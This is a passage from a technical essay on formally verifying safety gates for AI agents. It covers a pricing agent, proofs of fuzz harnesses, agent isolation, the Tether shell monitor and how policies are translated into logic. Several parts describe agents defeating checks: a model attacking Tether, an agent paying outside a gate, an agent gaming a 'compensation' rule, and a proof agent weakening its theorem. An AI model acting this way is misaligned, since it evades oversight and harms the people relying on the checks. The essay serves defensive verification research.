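The floor depends on the unit cost, which stays at 50 dollars in both the TLA+ model and the simulation. Akarlar describes the floor in several slightly different ways, one of which is 1.15 times the unit cost, or 57.50 dollars. In a real shop, suppliers raise their prices. If the unit cost jumps to 90 dollars while the shop charges 60 for its product, the floor by that formula rises to 103.50 dollars, which is above the shop's price.

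Even if GPT-4o proposes no change, the Guardian now raises the price from $60 to the floor of $103.50, an increase of 72.5 percent. The weekly limit of 50 percent would allow at most $90, so no price satisfies both rules. The price ends up at the floor because the Guardian applies that rule last.

TLC could not find this conflict because the cost never changes in the model. Even if the model let the cost change, TLC could have reached the 72.5 percent increase without reporting a violation. The four invariants that Akarlar lists cover the profit margin, the price cap and the two advertising limits, but not the weekly limit on price changes.

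As long as the cost is constant and the price starts at or above the floor, the weekly limit holds, because the Guardian never has to raise the price suddenly to reach the floor. Akarlar gives the initial price as 10 dollars, presumably a misprint for 100, because the Guardian would multiply a 10-dollar price almost sixfold in the first week.

To guarantee the weekly limit when costs change, one has to assume a limit on the changes. Suppose the unit cost k never rises by more than 50 percent in a week, and the current price p is at or above its floor, so p ≥ 1.15k. Then:

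> new floor ≤ 1.15 × 1.5k = 1.5 × 1.15k ≤ 1.5p

The Guardian can therefore always reach the new floor without breaking the weekly limit. In the example, the cost rose by 80 percent, so the assumption was false. The cost must also not exceed about 130 dollars. Above that, the floor is higher than the cap, so the condition L ≤ U fails and the Guardian sets a price above 150 dollars, which breaks one of the listed invariants.

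These assumptions are part of what defines coverage, and the shop can check them. If a supplier announces a larger increase than they allow, the shop can stop the agent and decide which rule to relax.

### What the simulation measured

All of this assumes that the price the shop charges has passed through the repair function. Every price does in the TLA+ model, but may not in the running agent. In a version with only the rules, the Guardian validates each action and repairs it if necessary. In the full system, called Chimera, GPT-4o is instructed to check three candidate actions with a tool, discard the invalid ones, and then choose and execute one. Akarlar's description doesn't specify whether the software repairs the chosen action before executing it. If the software doesn't, compliance depends on GPT-4o calling the tool and following its result.

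Akarlar compared both versions with GPT-4o alone over 52 simulated weeks. The agents' instructions were balanced, focused on sales volume, or focused on margins. In the simulation, demand depends on price, advertising, the season and "brand trust", a number that starts at 0.70 and tends to fall when the price rises sharply. Chimera adds a statistical predictor that estimates how each candidate action would affect profit and trust.

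| Instruction | System | Profit | Violations | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | GPT-4o alone | $1.34 million | 8.7% | −7.1% |
| Balanced | With rules | $1.69 million | 0 | −2.9% |
| Balanced | Chimera | $1.89 million | 0 | +10.0% |
| Volume | GPT-4o alone | −$99,000 | 82.7% | +5.7% |
| Volume | With rules | $658,000 | 0 | +2.9% |
| Volume | Chimera | $1.52 million | 0 | +1.8% |
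| Margin | GPT-4o alone | $1.62 million | 11.5% | −32.8% |
| Margin | With rules | $1.69 million | 0 | −10.0% |
| Margin | Chimera | $1.96 million | 0 | +10.8% |

When the instructions emphasized volume, the rules turned a loss into a profit because they stopped GPT-4o from discounting too far. With the margin-focused instruction, the rules-only agent broke no rule but still lost 10 percent of the brand's trust. No rule covered trust, and the rules allowed a price as high as 150 dollars.

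Chimera's lead is harder to interpret. When the other agents received a biased instruction, Chimera also had an explicit goal of maximizing both long-term profit and trust. The balanced comparison is fairer because all three agents had the same goal. In that comparison, Chimera earned about 12 percent more than the rules-only agent. But each result comes from a single simulated year with one random seed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is luck. Akarlar acknowledges this and leaves repeated runs to future work.

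Some of the figures also disagree. For GPT-4o alone with the margin-focused instruction, final trust is 0.47 in the results table but 0.36 in the text. For the rules-only agent with the volume-focused instruction, final trust is 0.72 in one place and 0.69 in another, so trust either rose or fell slightly. According to the text, the unguarded agent proposed selling below cost 43 times but had only 11 or 12 losing weeks, although every week of selling below cost loses money in this simulator. The 10 percent loss of trust under the rules is consistent throughout.

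### Proofs about one sequence of calls

A proof written in a proof assistant can cover far more inputs than a search, but the theorem proved may still concern only one way of using a program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent example, in which Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

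The project reused the libraries' fuzz harnesses. Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and a harness is a short program that feeds each input to the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned these tests into theorems. It compiled each library and its harness into one program, then stated as a theorem that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally without a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. If Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.

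The project included 239 harness entry points and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing rarely covers. A typical proof was about 600,000 lines long. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so they could not all have been tested one by one.

The theorems rest on formal models of the RISC-V processor and Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the theorems do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The 64 MB limit is easy to raise in principle, by changing a number in the specification and repeating the proof.

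Lim and colleagues are more concerned about the order of the calls. A fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, because its purpose is to feed in random data quickly. They illustrate the problem with a small library for reading a stream of bytes in pieces. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the stream. By mistake, it limits each read to the stream's total length instead. Here is what happens when a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream:

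| Read | Position before | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | Correct |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 16 bytes beyond the end |

The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. During that first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total length, so the faulty limit gives the right answer. The proof is valid for every input smaller than 64 MB, but an ordinary program that reads the stream in pieces will trigger the bug.

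Lim and colleagues wrote this library as an illustration, but they also studied real ones. In 29 libraries with published proofs, the fuzz harnesses called an average of 22.1 percent of the functions available to other programs. The figure was 58 percent for the compression library zlib and 6.5 percent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

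The same weakness would matter for an agent's payment tool. If the harness placed one order and let it settle, the gate that ignores holds would pass verification for every amount, because it fails only when a second order arrives before the first has settled.

Reusing harnesses was still a sensible way to start. It let the project handle 123 libraries in a few weeks without asking their developers for specifications, and the bugs it found were real. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) draw a similar distinction about an Anthropic employee who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize Anthropic's software kit for building agents, which led to 16 proposed code changes to fix bugs and timing faults. They call this an excellent way to find bugs but say that it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

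Specifications written for verification can lead to deeper theorems. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, using specifications that an AI agent wrote with human guidance. The theorems concern security properties such as authentication and the secrecy of earlier messages after an attacker steals a key. The machine-checked proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. People still have to judge whether those 26,000 lines describe the right behavior.

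### Removing the bounds

Some bounds are unnecessary, such as the week counter in the pricing model. None of the four invariants involves the week, so the counter only stops the search and keeps TLC from merging identical prices that occur in different weeks. Without it, each state would be a price and two advertising budgets. If the model stores prices in whole cents, as the count of 6,877 suggests, there are at most 9,251 prices between 57.50 and 150 dollars, and so about half a million states. The search would be about 15 times smaller. It would end only when no step led to a new state, so its result would hold for any number of weeks.

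When there are too many states to search, the usual method is to find an inductive invariant, as with the sum of charges and holds on the office card. A related method, k-induction, sometimes makes do with a simpler condition. It has two parts:

- The condition is true in the first k states of every run.
- Whenever the condition has been true in k successive states, it is true in the next state too.

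When k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction. A bounded search can establish the base case, and an SMT solver can often establish the inductive step.

Suppose each order on the card has to settle or be cancelled before the agent can place another. The gate that ignores holds is then safe, but ordinary induction on c ≤ 2,000 still fails at the state with 1,900 euros charged and 700 on hold. With k = 2, the induction step also includes the previous state. Only an order can create a hold, and the gate would have refused a 700-euro order when 1,900 had already been charged. No permitted step leads to the dangerous state, so the proof succeeds.

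On the original card, where several holds can exist at once, k-induction on c ≤ 2,000 fails for every k, even with the stricter gate. The condition allows a state the card can never reach, with no charges and a very large amount on hold. From that state, merchants can cancel small holds for as many steps as k requires, which leaves the charges unchanged. A hold of 2,500 euros can then settle and break the limit. The condition on the sum, c + h ≤ 2,000, excludes that state.

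#### Any number of agents

A cutoff argument removes a bound on the number of participants. Suppose a travel company runs many booking agents on one database and wants to prove that no two ever hold the same room. A model checker can examine two agents, but the company may run 50 today and 500 next year.

When a double booking occurs among 50 agents, two of them hold the same room. If the other 48 only booked rooms and cancelled their own bookings, those two could make all the same moves without them. The double booking therefore also occurs with just two agents, so an exhaustive check of two agents covers any number.

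This reasoning fails if agents depend on one another. For example, if expensive bookings need approval from two other agents, removing the approvers from the scenario may make the violating booking impossible. The smallest violation could then involve three or more agents, and checking two would miss it. The cutoff has to come from a proof about how the agents interact, because finding no violations with two or three agents does not by itself rule out a violation with four.

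#### Every legal sequence of calls

For libraries, Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls. In their example, the harness reads its input two bytes at a time, using one byte to select an operation (open, read or close) and the other as a length. It skips a read or a close when no stream is open. Different inputs produce different sequences, including two reads in a row, so a proof for all inputs covers all of them.

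Such a proof cannot follow the sequences one by one, so it needs an invariant that survives every call. For the stream, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the total length. A correct read preserves it:

> new position = position + min(bytes requested, length − position) ≤ length

The faulty read moves the position from 40 to 80 in a 64-byte stream, so the induction fails and reveals the bug.

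Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write harnesses for the 29 libraries, then checked the harnesses by hand. The new harnesses call an average of 89.3 percent of the functions. Running them as ordinary fuzz tests also revealed new bugs. The team has not proved the corresponding theorems, which it offers as challenges to other researchers. For real libraries, the invariants must describe complicated structures in memory, and the proofs must work on compiled code.

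Even the example harness has bounds. A single byte gives the stream's length, so no stream can exceed 255 bytes. The harness reads at most 63 bytes at a time, although the buffer holds 64, and it never has two streams open at once. These choices are convenient for an illustration, but they mean that a theorem about this harness would not quite cover every legal program.

Lim and colleagues want a guarantee for every program that makes only legal calls, so their harness leaves out calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A language model may make such a call by mistake or because someone tricked it. For the theorem to cover an agent, the deployed software has to refuse the calls that the harness leaves out.

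## Does every action pass through the check?

A gate can refuse a bad call only if the call reaches it. If the office agent knew the card number and could also use an ordinary web browser, it could buy the 300-euro chair directly from the shop. The induction on c + h would still be correct for every order that goes through the gate, but the card would be over budget. Complete mediation rules this out, and every guarantee about the real card depends on it. No proof about the gate's code can establish complete mediation, because it depends on the rest of the installation, namely which passwords, network connections and files the agent can reach.

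### Exclusive effects and isolated agents

Moon and Varshney call their version of the condition "effect exclusivity". Every externally visible effect the agent can produce must go through the software's fixed list of actions, and a modelled event must represent it. If this condition holds, a corollary extends their main theorem to the deployed program. That step is logically trivial, so the only difficulty is meeting the condition.

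To help ensure that every action passes through the check, Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system's controls to confine the agent's process. Engineers audit the sandbox, the operating system's kernel and the hardware, but have not proved them correct. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain extra privileges and stayed hidden for nearly a decade. A sandbox can cut off the network, but it cannot add up holds on a card, which is the verified software's job.

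For Ciliberto and colleagues, the tool models can be right only if every action passes through the check. Coverage requires a tool's model to include anything the agent can do on its own while the tool runs. Suppose 1,900 euros are committed and the agent pays another 300 euros outside the gate while the control routine is waiting. If the state is the card provider's total, it rises to 2,200, which the model of waiting doesn't include, so coverage fails. Engineers could add every payment the agent might make to that model, but then, as with unlimited charges, the contract could not start. If the state is the gate's own ledger, it stays at 1,900 and no longer describes the card, so fidelity fails, and adding outcomes to the tool models can't fix that.

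One could instead model the particular agent and show that it never pays outside the gate, but this would bring back the problem of predicting a language model. Ciliberto and colleagues restrict the agent's access instead. Their isolation assumption has three parts:

- Apart from the calls that the Airlock runs for it, nothing the agent does changes the world, the recorded state or a routine that is already running.
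- A routine receives only the call's input from the agent, and this input is fixed when the call starts.
- What happens during a call depends on the world, the state, the routine and that input, and not on anything the agent is computing in the meantime.

"The agent" here includes every process that runs for it: the model, the code that drives the model, and any program that either of them starts.

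These conditions allow a comparison with what the paper calls reference executions. In a reference execution, the same routine runs on the same input while none of the agent's processes is running. Merchants, hotels and the clock carry on as usual. Let E° describe what can happen in reference executions, and let Eᵅ describe what can happen when agent α is present. Under isolation, the agent adds nothing while a call runs, so for every agent α:

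> Eᵅ(i, s, s′) → E°(i, s, s′)

A tool model that covers E° therefore covers Eᵅ for every agent. Engineers can analyse the payment tool once, with no agent running, and the analysis remains valid when the operator switches language models. The same comparison works for fidelity.

Isolation usually means running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine that has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The agent's only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the company that hosts the model. Whatever the agent reads, including any secrets, then also goes to that company. In the travel contract, the passport's contents never reach the agent. Before signing, both parties can use remote attestation, a hardware-backed report of which software is running, to check that the Airlock is the version they reviewed. Somebody still has to establish that this software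 isolates the agent, because the report only identifies the software.

Isolation is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For instance, an agent could safely write to its own folder if no constraint or tool depended on that folder.

### How wide can the interface be?

Even when every action passes through the gate, a request may show little about what the action could do. A typed action has a name and a few arguments of known kinds, which are enough to identify its possible effects. Almost nothing about a shell command's effects can be determined from the command itself.

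| What the agent may request | What the gate learns from the request | A constraint it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a merchant up to a limit | The payee and the highest possible cost | Total commitments stay within the budget |
| Upload a file to a host | The file and its destination | Only listed files go to listed hosts |
| Run a shell command | The text of a program | Limits that apply to every program, such as no network access |

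If the account can read a confidential file and use the network, an arbitrary command might send the file out, so a safe gate has to refuse all commands or prove that each one it allows won't do this. Reading the command's text often doesn't help, since its effects also depend on the scripts it starts and the contents of files. For arbitrary commands, a proof can guarantee mostly what the sandbox already enforces.

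While an agent that buys office supplies hardly needs a shell, a programming agent needs one to run compilers, tests and scripts that nobody could list in advance.

### Running the command before deciding

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, keeps the shell but checks each command after running it. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the effects, and then decides whether to keep the results.

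In the main example, an agent works with a company's confidential inventory. It may read the inventory and upload a status report to api.github.com, but it must not send the inventory there. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and tries to upload the file again.

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
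| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a gate that considers each request separately has to treat them alike. This applies to Cedar and OpenShell, whose rules list permitted files and hosts. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, can consult a log of earlier calls, but it keeps no labels on files, so its rules have to list every sequence of copies by which confidential data might have reached the report. With m kinds of copying action and up to k copies in a row, that takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, or 120 for three kinds and up to four copies. Tether needs one rule, because the label is carried over with each copy.

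#### From system calls to labels

Programs act on files and networks through system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. When the agent proposes a command, a component called Isolate places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the existing files, but everything it writes goes into the layer. Isolate records the system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing network request.

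Isolate then translates this record into a sequence of 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. If a process has read one file and then writes to another, Isolate reports a copy. If the process has read several files before writing, Isolate reports that it combined them. If the process prints something, Isolate reports that the agent has read those files, since the output becomes part of the model's input. Isolate cannot determine whether the written data came from the files, so it over-approximates by assuming that it did.

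A monitor written in Lean 4 applies the policy. Its state has three parts: a label σ(r) for each file or host r, a label T for everything the agent has seen so far, and the agent's privilege level. Confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a separate scale marks data as trusted or untrusted. The symbol ⊔ means "the more restrictive of the two". In slightly simplified form:

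- Reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Writing to r changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T, because the text may come from what the agent has seen.
- Copying r to d gives d the label of r and leaves T unchanged.
- Uploading r changes no labels, but the policy allows it only if T ⊔ σ(r) is low enough for the destination.

Tether merges the layer into the real file system if the policy permits every action, and discards it otherwise. A network request can't wait until the command ends, because the program may need the reply. The monitor therefore checks everything the command has done so far before the proxy forwards the request. Once the request has gone, nothing can recall it. Similarly, discarding a copy of the file system couldn't undo a card payment, because the payment changes another company's records.

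None of the 11 actions lowers T. If the agent prints the inventory to check it, T becomes Sensitive, and the full policy then blocks uploads to outside hosts for the rest of the session, even uploads of a harmless report. Copying a file without printing it avoids this. Sistla and colleagues left out declassification, an approved lowering of a label, because their test policy didn't need it. An office agent that reads confidential files and later answers customers would probably need it.

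These are information-flow constraints, but they are weaker than noninterference, which a monitor that checks only one run at a time cannot enforce. Tether instead enforces the safety property that no labelled data flows to a forbidden host along the paths it tracks. Garby and colleagues' interpreter guarantees noninterference, but only for programs written in its own language, whereas Tether accepts ordinary Linux programs.

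#### Proof up to the translation

Sistla and colleagues use Lean to prove some general facts about the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule cannot cancel another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. They also prove that seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their tests hold for runs of any length. A language model searches for the proofs and Lean checks them.

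One invariant is that if T starts no higher than Sensitive, it never becomes Secret. The proof is by induction. Only reading a file and receiving network data can raise T, and the policy blocks both when the data's label is above Sensitive. If T and the new label are both at most Sensitive, so is the more restrictive of the two.

All these proofs start from the abstract actions and assume that the translation producing them is correct. If Isolate missed a copy, the report would keep the label Public, and the monitor would apply a correct rule to an incorrect label. Mistakes are most likely in this translation because Linux has many ways to move data between files.

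The evidence that the translation is correct comes from testing. A fuzzer generates a plan of file operations whose correct abstract actions are known, carries it out with randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and compares the monitor's decision and final labels with the correct ones. In a separate test, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to defeat Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40 percent of its attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the team had repaired the faults in Isolate. Unlike rewording a prompt, each repair fixes a specific bug. Still, a test with ten tasks and one attacking model cannot show that no bugs are left.

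#### Results on recorded runs

The main tests replayed recorded runs of programming and system-administration agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent pursued only an ordinary task, and in others it also pursued a harmful one. The comparison system was Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, reviews each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
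|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's false alarms were correct applications of its policy. In 50 of the 74 runs, the agent changed a protected system file without being asked to, and in 7 it contacted a host the task had not declared. The other 17 came from the over-approximation, because a search through the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether counts them all as read.

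The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of LinuxArena runs need a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a permitted edit to a program is harmful. A further 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involve background processes or databases. Tether can detect and block these but doesn't track the data inside them. It's unclear from the paper whether these percentages are shares of each whole benchmark. If they are, the fully modelled runs make up at most 35.5 percent of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4 percent of LinuxArena. Sistla and colleagues also don't report how many harmless runs a ban on background processes and databases would stop.

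A second reason for caution is that the team refined the policy by testing successive versions on benchmark runs and reports no separate set of unseen runs. The false-alarm rate could well be higher on new tasks. Even at 4.7 percent, if one run in 10,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 465 harmless runs for each harmful one. And because the runs were recordings, the results don't show whether an agent could have finished its task after a refusal.

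Tether is an advance for agents that need a shell, because its labels give a proof a specific subject. For payments, a typed action is still better, because the gate can read the amount from the request instead of inferring it.

### What remains trusted

Tether's trusted base includes the Linux kernel, the system-call tracer, the temporary file layer, the network proxy, Isolate's translation, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. A gate for typed actions needs no tracer, but it still depends on an operating system, a processor, and a parser that reads each request correctly. AI systems have recently made it much easier to prove some of these components correct instead of trusting them.

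*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding faults in Lean's proof-checking kernel, and links to two reports on such faults from August 2026. Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. The compiler that built con-leche could still have faults, so the team also produced a version in the programming language Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would have to occur in both languages to affect both kernels. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, so the extra check is practical to run.

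Publishing exactly what a proof assumes also helps. *PerMIT* reports that its main theorems depend on only two standard axioms, with no placeholder for a missing proof. It also states which parts Lean has not checked, including its probability bounds and its protocol for sharing memory between users.

It is harder to avoid trusting the compiler. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that cryptographic programs written in Rust meet their standards, but the proof assumes that the Rust compiler translates them faithfully. One solution is to verify the compiler. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) ports CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean. It proves that if the source program has no undefined behavior, the compiled program does only what the source allows. Users must still trust the definitions of C and assembly language, along with some unverified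 code, such as the linker that produces the final program.

The other solution is to prove the theorem about the finished machine code. *SafeJIT* (2026) does this for an engine that translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. The C compiler, assembler and linker no longer have to be trusted, because the proof is about their output. The proof still relies on a formal model of the RISC-V processor, a description of how Linux loads the program and handles its system calls, and Lean's checking software. The description of Linux is deliberately pessimistic and allows any system call to fail with any error code, except the two that end the program. The proof therefore treats the operating system's errors much as havoc treats the model's actions.

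AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's verification system, is the largest example. Chaudhuri and colleagues used it to prove theorems about Signal's compiled machine code, with a formal model of the AArch64 processors found in most phones. The proof has about 250 lines for every line that people have to trust. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the proof's length as "over three million lines" rather than 6.5 million, but the difference hardly matters to a user because Lean checks those lines and nobody has to trust them. The scope matters more, because the theorems cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

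Proofs about agent gates do not yet extend to machine code. Tether relies on Lean's compiler and runtime being correct, and Moon and Varshney's verified PocketFlow relies on the same for Dafny's compiler and the Python runtime. A gate for a spending limit is far smaller than Signal's code, so a proof about the gate's machine code now looks feasible.

Such a proof would still depend on the operating system and hardware to isolate the agent. The simplest way to reduce that dependence is to put the gate and the card credentials on a separate computer that accepts only typed orders. A fault in the agent's operating system could then expose the agent's files but not the card credentials.

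## Does the constraint say what people meant?

Even if every action must pass through the gate, the gate enforces only the constraint as written. If the budget rule doesn't mention the condition of the goods, the office agent can spend all 2,000 euros on broken chairs without violating the rule.

Adequacy is the assumption that obeying the written constraint gives people the protection they wanted. A proof can link the constraint to a precise definition of safety, as it did for the payment ledger, but only the parties can judge whether that definition covers what they care about. Ciliberto and colleagues chart the evidence for each assumption behind a contract, and they mark this judgement as a risk the parties knowingly accept.

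Written constraints can be inadequate because the rule that mattered is missing, a formula means something different from the sentence it came from, or a formula is true only because there is nothing for it to apply to.

### Rules nobody wrote

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Every booking obeys the contract, and the family cannot use the trip. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its goal is roughly this:

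> For each night n in {1, 2, 3} there is a booking (h, n, m), and the visa is granted.

Here h is the hotel and m is the amount. Rooms in three different cities meet this goal, and so does a single bed for the whole family, unless the booking tool rules them out. The contract is a simple illustration, and another clause would close the gap. But in use the gap would be expensive, because automatic payment protects an agency that has found a loophole as well as an honest one.

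No contract specifies everything its parties care about (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield 2019, cited by Ciliberto and colleagues). People cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and some terms are useless because no outsider could tell whether the parties kept them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that contracts between people still work because law and custom fill the gaps. A travel agent who booked three cities for a family holiday would probably have to refund the money, even if the contract had no clause about cities. A gate cannot use law or custom this way, so it applies the clauses as written.

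A gap in the rules does more harm when the agent looks for the best option they allow. Suppose 100 chairs on sale meet the written rule and two of them are unsafe. An agent that chooses at random buys an unsafe chair 2 percent of the time. But if the unsafe chairs are also the cheapest, because their maker skipped the safety tests, an agent that looks for the lowest price buys one every time, even if it isn't malicious. The proof about the gate holds for both agents, but the second buys an unsafe chair 50 times as often. The pricing agent that kept every rule and still lost a tenth of its brand's trust is a milder case of the same problem.

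Many projects don't write rules at all. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Forty-nine (61 percent) give the agent no policy, and another 19 (24 percent) give only goals, such as refusing anything unsafe, without defining terms like "unsafe". Only seven state rules precise enough to check against a record of what the agent did. The researchers could not classify the other five.

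Without a stated rule, even the same people may label similar test cases inconsistently. In one benchmark for sales agents, the correct response to a question about whether a potential customer is "qualified" is to refuse on privacy grounds, but in another task the correct response to almost the same question is to answer it. No rule could satisfy both labels. The researchers concede that benchmarks reflect what their developers find interesting, and a bank presumably has more written policies than a research group. Still, safety scores from most of these benchmarks measure agreement with unwritten expectations.

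### How much of a policy can a program check?

Where people do write rules, a program can check most of them. The same researchers sorted the requirements for agents in three domains by whether ordinary code could enforce them.

| Agent | Requirements | Checkable by a program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 | 60% |
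| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The medical policy is less realistic than the others because language models wrote it. The counts also leave out statements that don't restrict the agent, such as a description of what a customer's profile contains.

Of the 93 checkable requirements, 88 need only simple measures, such as comparing two values before a call, asking the user for confirmation, or displaying a fixed message. For example, before the airline's agent cancels a ticket, the software compares a customer number with the ticket owner's. Like the shop's refund rule, this check would pass for a stranger if the agent looked up the owner's number and supplied it. It would be safer for the software to take the number from the customer's login.

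The other 33 requirements, about 26 percent, fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral when talking to a patient. Some forbid the agent to invent information. Others set the order of the conversation, such as asking for personal details before trip details. The rest depend on common sense, like the airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

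Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that a program can check. The researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it turns away a customer who asks for some money back after a delay. It also lets the agent write "reply 'compensation' if you would like some", which satisfies the new rule while doing what the old one forbids. A better way to enforce the order of the conversation is to split the work between two agents, so that the one that handles trips starts only after the other has the personal details.

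The researchers then measured whether the checks interfere with the agents' work.

| Agent | Model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Success rose in every row, although the two airline gains are small enough to be due to chance. In additional medical tasks where the user tries to provoke a violation, GPT-5 broke a rule 62 percent of the time without the checks. With the checks, violations of the rules they enforce fell to zero, as expected.

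The car benchmark's own compliance score covers the whole policy and comes partly from a language model judge. It rose from 83 to 97 percent, so about 3 percent of runs still broke the policy, unless the judge was wrong about them.

A rule that a program could check may also remain unwritten because nobody involved knows enough to write it. The researchers left out 10 of the 34 checkable medical requirements for this reason. One of them concerned the right dosage units for different drugs, which would have taken a pharmacist to list.

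### From a sentence to a formula

Language models increasingly translate policies into logic, and they get the grammar right more often than the meaning. Dantas and colleagues found that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90 percent of the time. The review's clearest figures on meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model describes planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for starting situations, actions and goals. GPT-4o's descriptions were well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but equivalent to the correct problem in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent on equivalence.

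GPT-4o is much older than today's best models, and planning problems differ from safety rules. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their review's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. But more recent work, which Tolmach and Klaus summarize, also finds a large gap.

| Task | Well formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning problems in PDDL (GPT-4o) | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean | 89.5% | 60.5% |
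| Models of real software in TLA+ | Nearly 100% | About 46% |

The tasks in the table differ, so it doesn't show a trend. In one of the TLA+ cases, a team asked Claude for a model of how the database etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the version in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Having a second language model review the translation helps only partly. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

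One wrong word or omission can make a constraint differ from what people meant. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) uses the example of a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy. A patient needs urgent treatment if the upper reading stays at 160 or more or the lower one at 110 or more. If a programmer writes "and" instead of "or", a patient whose reading stays at 170 over 100 would not get urgent treatment. In a guideline for infants with fever, if the programmer leaves out one blood count, a 22-day-old baby who should stay in hospital is sent home.

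The researchers planted these errors, and the SMT solver Z3 found them by searching for a patient whose treatment breaks a safety property that the researchers had stated separately from the rules. If a single misreading had produced both the rule and the property, Z3 would have found no conflict between them. Having different people write the rule and the property therefore helps, although two people can still misread a sentence in the same way.

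Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes getting the specification, the model and the assumptions right. Their example is a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another program can interrupt. A valid proof of the wrong property is useless. They also note that specifying seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with only about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years.

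They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but the figures above support what they say. A spending limit is much easier to specify than a kernel, but even the one-line budget for the office card turned out to depend on holds, tips, fees and lost receipts.

Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem it must prove. PC2's Airlock prevents this for individual calls by forming each theorem statement itself, but an agent that also drafts the contract could still weaken the contract.

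### Rules that apply to nothing

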